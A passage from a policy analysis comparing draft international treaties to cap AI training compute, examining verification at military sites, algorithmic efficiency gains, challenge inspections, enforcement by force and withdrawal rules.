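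In 30 days, the agency's 2,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If sensors and declarations accounted for that total to within 5%, the uncertainty would be about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could then rule out a new training run at the 10^24 limit, but not a banned post-training run or a run large enough to need approval. To confirm that the agency had not passed 10^22 FLOP in that month, they would have to account for its computing to within about 0.2%.

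Power meters alone are unlikely to be that accurate. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about features in the chips and network taps, which can show exactly what code ran and what data moved. These methods are also the most likely to expose a classified site's secrets, so a lower training limit, which needs more accurate checks, makes confidentiality harder to protect. Whatever its other weaknesses, ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be much easier to check at a defence site than MIRI's lower limits.

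Negotiators who want the lower limits could ask for less precise proof at sensitive sites. Inspectors there might only have to rule out training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and rely on slow cables, whistleblowers and national intelligence for smaller ones. That would be a concession to defence ministries, and other Parties would be right to ask for it in writing.

Governments can find out how much inspection they could tolerate before any treaty is in place. In the late 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain staged practice inspections at its own military sites to see what inspectors would learn and what its staff could keep from them. A government could do the same at one of its supercomputers, with its own officials acting as the foreign inspectors, starting with a machine that does no secret work.

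## What a limit on training compute does not reach

Even a perfect inspection of declared chips would show only that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model. An army could still be running models that developers finished before the treaty took effect. Training methods also improve, so a run within the limit would produce a more capable model each year. The drafts differ widely in how they deal with old models and better methods.

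### Models that already exist

Read literally, the Miotti draft's ban on possession would require every Party's armed forces to delete any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, old or new, including copies on classified networks.

A government that wanted to keep its existing models could cite the summary that precedes the articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In the summary, states "agree not to develop" systems beyond the limit, with no mention of possession. The argument is weak because the summary is not part of the treaty and "possession" ordinarily covers old models as well as new ones. Still, the drafters may have been thinking mainly of future models, and a sentence on existing ones would remove the ambiguity.

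Deletion would be very hard to check. A trained model is a file, and at eight bits per parameter DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No satellite or power meter could detect a stored copy. Running the model takes more hardware, but two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory.

The ban would work better against companies than against armies. The draft requires states to prepare emergency plans, for example to withdraw access to a dangerous model's API, the interface through which customers use it over the internet. Officials can see whether a company has withdrawn access, but an army with its own copy of the model could keep using it without the API.

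Under the MIRI agreement, armed forces could keep using any model that existed when the agreement entered into force, whatever its size. They could also give it up to 10^22 FLOP of further training without reporting it. That is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on another 45 billion tokens, several times the length of English Wikipedia, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. An army could therefore adapt a powerful model to its own manuals and reports without asking permission.

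The date of entry into force is a poor cut-off for this exemption, because the longer negotiations lasted, the more models governments could keep. A government that expected the treaty to succeed would also have a reason to finish its largest training run before that date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before it opened for signature. An AI treaty could likewise exempt only models finished before negotiations began.

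### Few rules on use

The MIRI agreement hardly restricts what an army does with an existing model. The army could use the model to select targets or write software for cyberattacks, since the agreement does not regulate weapons. The agreement does forbid anyone to deploy superintelligence, and its ban on certain research applies whether people or AI models do the work.

Scher and colleagues justify this partly by saying that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that using existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. But Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies now report that AI is speeding up their own research. These reports weaken the case for treating use as harmless, though they do not prove that today's models could produce superintelligence under a training cap. Scher and colleagues also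 warn that monitoring use will become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advance before an agreement.

The agreement also lacks a clear way to deal with an existing model that turns out to be dangerous. Suppose somebody discovers a way of prompting an old model that greatly improves its ability to design weapons. The Director-General of the technical body could immediately lower the training limits, but that would not affect a finished model. The technical body can order chips to be switched off if it cannot verify that nobody is misusing them, but that power might not apply if it knew exactly what an army was running. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to watch for better prompting methods, so it should also have the power to suspend a particular model.

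The Miotti draft is stricter, because it bans the use of "highly dangerous" systems regardless of compute. It does not say who would decide that an army's model had become highly dangerous. ControlAI's application licences would cover some new uses of licensed models, although its brief is mainly about companies.

### Aguirre's cap on operating speed

Anthony Aguirre proposes two caps that limit use more directly in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and an AI system could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both caps later. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

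The speed cap equals the rated 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce one token, so a system at the cap could in theory produce more than a billion tokens per second. Hardly any military application would need that much output. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway superintelligence, which might think very fast or coordinate a huge number of copies. He describes an AI system as connected neural networks and other software, so a developer should not be able to avoid the cap by linking many smaller models.

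Chips could enforce the cap by running no faster than a set speed or by connecting only to approved chips. Either method would depend on hardware security that a hostile government could not defeat.

Aguirre's cap on total computation is a thousand times MIRI's training limit, and he chose a figure larger than any model had used when he wrote. He accepts that caps this high would probably not prevent human-level AI. For human-level AI, he relies more on safety regulation and on making developers legally liable for harm. Liability would do little to restrain a defence ministry, since many countries protect their governments from lawsuits over military operations.

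The MIRI agreement lets the technical body slow chips down only to help inspectors distinguish permitted work from prohibited work. A separate limit on computing speed would cover some of the use that a training limit does not reach. It would have to be much lower than Aguirre's to affect most armies, and inspectors would need to know which chips were working together.

### How efficiency gains weaken the limit

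If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP carried out after t years matches a run of C × g^t FLOP today. For the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the treaty limit after three years gives:

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer could obey the limit and, in three years, train a model that would take 27 times the permitted compute today. That rate comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 and mainly covers pre-training. Later estimates are higher.

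Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then compared models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the most capable models of each period, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year for reasons other than compute. The yearly saving is therefore:

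e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A second calculation, which tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, gave a figure of about ninefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

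| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | What a 10^24 FLOP run matches after three years | Time until a 10^22 FLOP run matches 10^24 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study cited by MIRI | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI post, low end | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 years |
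| 60-fold | MIRI post, high end | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, training runs too small for the MIRI agreement to monitor would, in less than three years, produce models as capable as those the smallest banned runs would produce today.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed constant. Over three years, that would add up to about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on their scale.

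### How uncertain the estimates are

These figures depend heavily on a few assumptions. The sixfold estimate rests on three families of Meta's models, with separate estimates of about 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain at all to 50-fold. With no gain, the treaty limit would never weaken, while with a 50-fold gain every year, a 10^24 FLOP run would match one of 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP after three years.

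The MIRI post's estimate may be too high because newer models may seem to need less computation than they do. Developers may tune them to do well on standard tests, and test questions can leak into the training data. Many newer models also use more computation to answer each question, which the training total does not include.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and suggests that relaxing some assumptions could change them almost tenfold, but finds that nearly all the evidence points to very fast progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

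The rate of algorithmic progress may also differ between large and small training runs. Ho and colleagues assume it does not because they lack the data to test this, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains depend strongly on scale. A 2024 estimate put total progress over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the paper suggests it could have been 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. The treaty limits are far above 10^16 FLOP, so that low rate would not apply to them, but models trained at those limits might still improve more slowly than the largest ones.

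The same paper attributes 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. A smooth yearly rate therefore hides long periods of small improvements and occasional large jumps. A treaty limit could work well for several years and then become much too high within months.

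Negotiators should not treat the threefold rate as cautious, since the central estimates from newer models are higher. But a fixed schedule that assumes sixty-fold progress would soon ban very small models, perhaps for no good reason.

### How the drafts would revise their limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes both of its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and predicts that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. States would review the ban threshold at their yearly conference until the proposed agency takes over. The text does not specify how the conference would decide on a change or what would happen if the states could not agree.

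Because this draft bans possession, lowering the threshold can outlaw models that were lawful when trained. Suppose a defence ministry lawfully trains a model for summarising intelligence with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the conference cut the cap to a third each year to offset a threefold annual gain in training efficiency, the cap would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after the second cut, and the ministry would have to delete its model. With a sixfold gain, it would have to do so after the first cut. Better training methods do not make an old model more dangerous, so states should apply each cut only to models trained after it, unless someone has found a better way to use the older ones.

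In the MIRI agreement, the technical body can test models from declared training runs to see how capable they are for the compute used. The Director-General may then propose a change to the limit or, in urgent cases, impose one for 30 days, after which it needs the Executive Council's approval. All Parties would also attend a review conference every three years. If training efficiency tripled each year and the limit stayed the same, by the first conference a training run within the limit could match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start.

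Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus on the Council protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, but the same rule can keep an outdated limit in place. A better rule would keep an emergency cut in force until both countries agreed to reverse it, though defence ministries would prefer the present wording. This rule would give the Director-General a great deal of power, so an independent panel might have to confirm the evidence for the cut.

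The AI safety institutes could revise the conditional treaty's audit threshold more easily than states could revise a ban, because a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary audit rather than a forbidden project. The 2023 open letter took a firmer view and called for falling thresholds. If the limit fell automatically unless states agreed to stop it, a government that wanted a higher limit would have less reason to delay.

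Any reduction in the compute needed for a given level of ability also makes monitoring harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability almost fourfold each year. Authorities would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing, or a large share from the start. Smaller training needs would also make it more practical to spread a project over scattered groups of chips.

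### Restricting research

To slow gains that a compute limit does not reach, Article VIII of the MIRI agreement restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training them outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as medicine, materials or climate modelling, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

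Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute alone would fail. They worry about sudden gains in efficiency as well as the steady yearly ones, and cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They also want the option of restricting entirely different approaches to AI, which might need far less compute than today's methods.

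A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as either "controlled" or "banned". States would monitor controlled research and make it available to that division. They would not conduct banned research or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. These obligations would bind a defence laboratory in the same way as the limit on training, because the state itself accepts them.

The research rules could intrude on a laboratory more than the training rules do. Every Party has a representative in the division, so a laboratory doing controlled work might have to disclose it to many countries, not only the United States and China. Those two countries could also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research, such as a military AI laboratory. The clause that allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites applies to computer clusters,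 but the research articles contain no equivalent.

The number of people a state would need to monitor depends on which groups it includes. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. States could interview researchers, track where they work, and punish violations. They could also offer researchers other paid work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

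Governments have restricted ideas before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. Defence laboratories already know how to work under such rules. But nuclear secrecy did not stop other countries from building bombs, and AI research needs much less specialised equipment than enriching uranium.

A ban on research may also miss progress that comes from better training data. Epoch AI suggests that such data might account for most of the gains usually credited to better algorithms. The MIRI definitions include the curation and generation of data among the methods for creating frontier models, but Article VIII does not clearly restrict the collection of better data. A ministry could pay experts to write thousands of worked examples without inventing any new method. Inspectors would see that data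 before a run above 10^22 FLOP, and the agreement should specify whether they can refuse approval because of its quality.

Some evidence suggests that the limit on training would slow research even without a separate ban. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran small tests, and found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. If that remains true, people limited to small runs would struggle to find the next major advance.

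Even an imperfect research ban can be useful. If it cut yearly algorithmic gains from 3-fold to 1.2-fold, a run at 10^24 FLOP after ten years would match one of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP today, rather than 6 × 10^28. Nobody knows whether a ban could slow progress that much. The Miotti draft defines "algorithmic improvement" but never restricts it, so its limit would depend entirely on the yearly revisions to keep up with better algorithms.

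### Compute as a measure of risk

In 2024, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work well. Small models can outperform older and larger ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training with relatively little extra compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. A limit set between the two would have allowed GPT-5 while banning GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

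Also in 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter. Their argument fits the conditional treaty, where crossing the threshold leads to an audit, and the part of the MIRI agreement that requires inspectors to examine runs above 10^22 FLOP.

The filter argument gives less support to MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP, which rests on precaution. But a filter that misses dangerous small models would be a problem for every draft, and Hooker's criticism is strongest on that point. The Miotti draft expressly lets states add national rules based on tests, dangerous capabilities or areas of use, but these help only if a government is willing to apply them to its own army.

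### Computing spent while a model is running

The objection has grown stronger since 2024, because developers have found ways to make a finished model more capable by using more computation on each answer. Reasoning models do this by working through many intermediate steps before they reply. Ho and colleagues report that every model that set a new high on their capability scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. They also find that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method for detecting such changes produces many false alarms.

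A training limit does not count any of this computation. Scher and colleagues see this trend as an early sign that training compute may become less important, and they warn that a breakthrough in the use of models could suddenly endanger the agreement. In their notes, they call for restrictions on research into better ways of running models. But the examples in Article VIII concern training and chips, so the article should mention running models too.

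The same computation can also run more copies of a model. Tadepalli examines whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or human researchers. For this to happen in his model, AI must become able to do a growing share of the research tasks, because otherwise the work left to humans limits progress. Each chip must also do more work on the tasks AI can already perform, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

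He estimates that the work a chip can do grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At the central rate, the same chips could do almost 16 times as much after three years. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. The result shows why the number of running models matters. It does not show that research would accelerate under a training limit, because his model leaves out any shortage of computing for training or experiments, which a treaty would create.

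Suppose a defence ministry has 50,000 declared chips and uses them all to run a model from before the treaty. If only slow cables connected the chips, inspectors could be confident that the ministry was not training a large model. But they could not tell whether thousands of copies of the model were translating documents or searching for a better training method, a kind of research the agreement forbids. To find out, they would have to see what the ministry was asking the model to do, which is the information it would least want to share.

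## Suspected secret programmes, refusal and withdrawal

Monitoring declared chips cannot reveal a cluster that a government has left off its register. Suppose the United States and China are both Parties to the MIRI agreement, and American intelligence officers suspect that a Chinese army base is training a model on 2,000 undeclared H100s. At half their rated 8-bit speed, the chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the agreement allows, in just under six days. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which might not stand out at a large base.

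### Spies and whistleblowers

The Americans would have to gather most of the evidence themselves. Under Article X of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, each Party uses its satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing to check on the others, and none may interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. The technical body has a division that collects what the Parties find, but it has no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues think giving it spies would be unprecedented and unnecessary, since every state already has a strong reason to watch for superintelligence.

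Sales records could help reveal a secret programme, because even a classified one probably bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. The IAEA has similarly relied on intelligence from its members, which helped expose undeclared enrichment in Iran and led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This suits the United States when it is investigating China. But if Japan reported the same base, the technical body would have to give Japan's evidence to China, the government under suspicion, so Japan would do better to take it directly to the United States.

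Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside military facilities, so their draft also relies on people who work there to report violations. A Party may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison anyone who reports a violation in good faith with credible information, and secrecy contracts cannot prevent such reports. Other Parties must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. China, for example, would be promising not to punish an army officer who revealed a secret training run in this way. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but worried that this might look like paying people to betray their countries.

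The duty to share everything could undermine whistleblower protection. The technical body must keep a whistleblower's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, yet it must also give China "all information it receives". An officer who reported anonymously might be safe, but the safety of one who gave their name would depend on how lawyers reconciled the two clauses. The agreement should give confidentiality priority and withhold evidence from a suspected government until an inspection begins. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same whistleblower rules but no duty to give the two powers everything.

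### The suspect has a veto

With enough evidence, the United States could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site where a state suspects a violation. Any Party can do so, and the Executive Council can also propose an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis. But approval requires consensus between the Council's two initial members, so China could block an inspection of its own base, and the United States could block one of an American base. The text does not require a member to recuse itself when it is the suspected violator.

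In their commentary, Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a "critical function" and warn that, without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat. But they do not discuss what happens if a Council member blocks an inspection of itself. The closest they come is to say that the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on their own intelligence. That might be enough for the United States, which could also treat a Chinese refusal as evidence. It would help a country like India much less if India suspected a violation at an American base.

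Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. With only two members on the MIRI agreement's Council, excluding the accused would let the accuser decide alone. The agreement could instead have an independent panel confirm that the evidence is credible, then let the inspection proceed unless the panel objects.

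The book draft handles this much better. Eight of its 15 Council members can approve an inspection and none has a veto, so even the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not block one together. The later MIRI agreement probably dropped this rule to make its terms more acceptable to the two powers, but dropping it made the agreement a good deal less credible.

### A day's warning

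If China consented, it would have to open the base within 24 hours of the Council's call. The Chemical Weapons Convention can allow more than four days between an inspection team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. Speed matters more for computing because someone can erase a model and its training records in minutes.

The chips are harder to remove. A standard eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 2,000 H100s in these servers weigh more than 32 tonnes. While the inspectors wait, the text lets others watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. It assigns the searches to officials from "a Party" without saying which one, so China might claim that its own officials qualify. The requesting state should have the right to send its own officials to do the searches.

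Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise a data centre as soon as they enter. Finding 2,000 undeclared chips would establish a violation even if nobody could recover what the chips had computed, but an empty hall would establish very little.

Under the MIRI agreement, both China and the United States would have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of acceptable people, but China could still agree to an inspection and then reject everyone proposed for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object to people on the general list of inspectors, but it can't reject members of a team once it has notice of their inspection. The MIRI agreement should adopt that rule.

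Each Party would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, unless the Council changed the number by consensus. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, though at declared sites. A quota prevents harassment, but this one would be too low for finding small clusters. The lower estimate of 100,000 H100s smuggled into China would be enough for 1,000 hidden clusters of 100 chips, which would take 50 years to inspect at 20 a year. The quota suits a few large sites that another state has good evidence about.

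China might also agree to the inspection and then refuse to let the inspectors in. North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in 1993 and soon announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the MIRI agreement, a refusal would breach the duty to grant access, and the matter would go to dispute resolution.

### Disputes and sanctions

Article XI also lets a state raise a concern before asking for an inspection. China would have to acknowledge an American complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before using force, but the Council has no deadline for its decision. In the five days allowed for clarification, the suspected cluster could perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, most of the compute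 needed for a training run at the limit.

If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make China give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. But proactive decisions need consensus, and that rule would presumably apply to the finding too, so China could block the finding. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council might take its recommendations to the UN Security Council, where both powers also have a veto. The article does not provide for a court to hear the case.

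The United States could still impose its own sanctions without a finding. A threat of sanctions from a smaller country accusing either power would be much weaker.

### Protective Actions

The veto does not protect China from force. With credible evidence, any Party can act under Article XII without the Council's permission. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb them. Aaron Scher had also included destroying infrastructure among the possible responses in his August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

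The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. All Parties, including the target, agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The Council reviews the action afterwards. If a critical finding needs consensus, the United States could block one against itself for bombing a Chinese base. Under the same voting rule, China could block an inspection of that base.

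The legal basis for using force is weak. Article XII of the MIRI agreement invokes the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before an attack, and training a model is very different from an attack in the usual sense. The Charter also prevails over conflicting treaties, so the agreement's Parties could not give themselves a new right to bomb a state that never joined.

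Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These cases show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes. Other governments don't always accept it, and in 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

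### When the suspect has nuclear weapons

An American airstrike on a Chinese army base could start a nuclear war. Chinese commanders might have only minutes to decide whether the missiles were aimed at a data centre or were the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. A promise not to treat the strike as aggression would hardly reassure them. Article XII does not distinguish between targets that have nuclear weapons and those that do not.

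Scher and colleagues come closest to discussing this case in a footnote, which compares the creation of one superintelligence by a non-signatory to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and concludes that others must treat it accordingly. If the two dangers are comparable, some risk of nuclear war may be justified to prevent superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument openly in TIME in 2023, writing that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

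Scher and colleagues want states to use force only as a last resort and hope that an explicit threat will make it unnecessary. They have in mind leaders who wrongly expect a recklessly built superintelligence to benefit them. Fear of an attack might stop such leaders even though they do not fear the superintelligence itself.

Some readers of MIRI's *The Coalition* objected to this part of the plan. One feared a fight between the two powers. Another thought it politically unrealistic for members to regulate countries that had not joined, and doubted that a superpower would hand over power it could never take back.

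The comparison with nuclear war holds only if the suspected project could produce a superintelligence, which is only an assumption in the agreement. Risking a nuclear exchange over a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be absurd, because many existing models were trained with more compute. A secret run a thousand times larger would be a harder case, but China would know how reluctant any American president would be to attack. I doubt the threat of airstrikes would add much to the deterrent effect of sanctions and sabotage.

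In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention a less dangerous option, in which the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters that let either country shut them down permanently. The switches would not work on undeclared chips at a secret base. But if factories built every new chip to need regular approval from several countries, a hidden chip would eventually stop working too. This would work only if a determined state could not break the hardware locks.

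### States that never join

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted without enforcement against other countries, the next developer could catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Critics argue that this risk could prevent an agreement, because no leader wants to stop and be overtaken by someone less careful. MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could detect and deter projects elsewhere.

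The presumption against sending AI chips to a non-Party also covers chipmaking equipment. Sending even ordinary chips there requires the technical body's permission if they were made with a 28-nanometre process or better. These include the main processors in current phones and laptops, so a government that stayed out of the treaty might have trouble supplying its people with everyday electronics.

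A non-Party could still rent AI chips in a member's monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. Joining would let a country own and make AI chips under supervision without the threat of force. But cutting off supplies would not remove the chips a non-Party already had. A non-Party with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

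The agreement also allows only Parties to own potentially dangerous AI chips, but a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. A non-Party would therefore not be bound by this rule or by the promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action. If a non-Party had nuclear weapons, Parties would face the same danger as in the Chinese case, without even a formal promise of restraint.

Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, while China claims the island and would oppose its joining as a state. If members treated Taiwan as outside the agreement, the rules could stop ASML from supplying chipmaking machines to TSMC. Scher and colleagues propose following nuclear practice, in which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

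### Leaving the agreement

A Party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. Before leaving, the Party would have to permanently disable all its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or move them out of the country and place them under control approved by the Executive Council. After it withdrew, other states could still take Protective Actions if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

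Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. They point to North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their withdrawal terms go further than any they readily found elsewhere, because a country that left with its chips could immediately start a banned training run, and others might follow.

A small country could perhaps comply with the withdrawal terms. To leave, though, the United States would have to disable or export all its supercomputers, including El Capitan, which it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, and give up its advanced chip factories. A US government that left because it feared a Chinese breakthrough would want to keep those machines even more. It could ignore the terms, and the other Parties would again have to threaten a nuclear power.

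The agreement also needs a rule for what happens when one of the Council's two members leaves, but it has none. The Council decides by consensus, so during the 12 months the United States could veto every proposal for where its chips should go. After it left, China would apparently be the only member and could decide policy for all the remaining parties.

### How the other texts compare

The book draft has nearly the same rules on disputes, the use of force, non-Parties and withdrawal, though its international agency would approve where a departing state's chips went. Its Council could find by majority vote that a state, including the United States or China, had violated the treaty. Such a finding would give sanctions more legitimacy, but would not make an airstrike on either country less dangerous.

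The Miotti draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, contains much milder measures. States would report any "individual or group" suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. A hotline would connect their leaders. The Security Council could order sanctions or force under its existing powers, but China could veto action over its own base. States would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

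The Miotti draft would enter into force once only two countries had ratified it, but it has no rules for dealing with countries that haven't joined. Members would have to prohibit transfers of models above the cap but could sell AI chips to anyone. A state could leave on six months' notice, after explaining which extraordinary events had endangered its interests, and would keep all its hardware. This fairly easy exit makes joining less risky for a cautious government.

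| Text | Approval of a challenge inspection | Response to a violation | Non-Parties | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Consensus of the United States and China | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, possibly force | Chip sales presumed denied; force possible | 12 months; clusters removed or disabled |
| Book draft | Majority of a 15-member Council | Same as the MIRI agreement | Same as the MIRI agreement | Same as the MIRI agreement |
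| Miotti draft | Left to negotiation | Reports to the Security Council; peaceful settlement | No provision | 6 months; hardware kept |

Under *A Narrow Path*, national regulators' penalties would not apply to a foreign army, so the international institutions of the plan's second phase would deal with the Chinese base.

The conditional treaty relies on states to enforce it, which works when a company defies its government but not when the government itself is hiding a project. Negotiators who followed the recommendations by Scholefield and colleagues would still have to decide who could order an inspection over a government's objection, and on what terms a state could leave the treaty.
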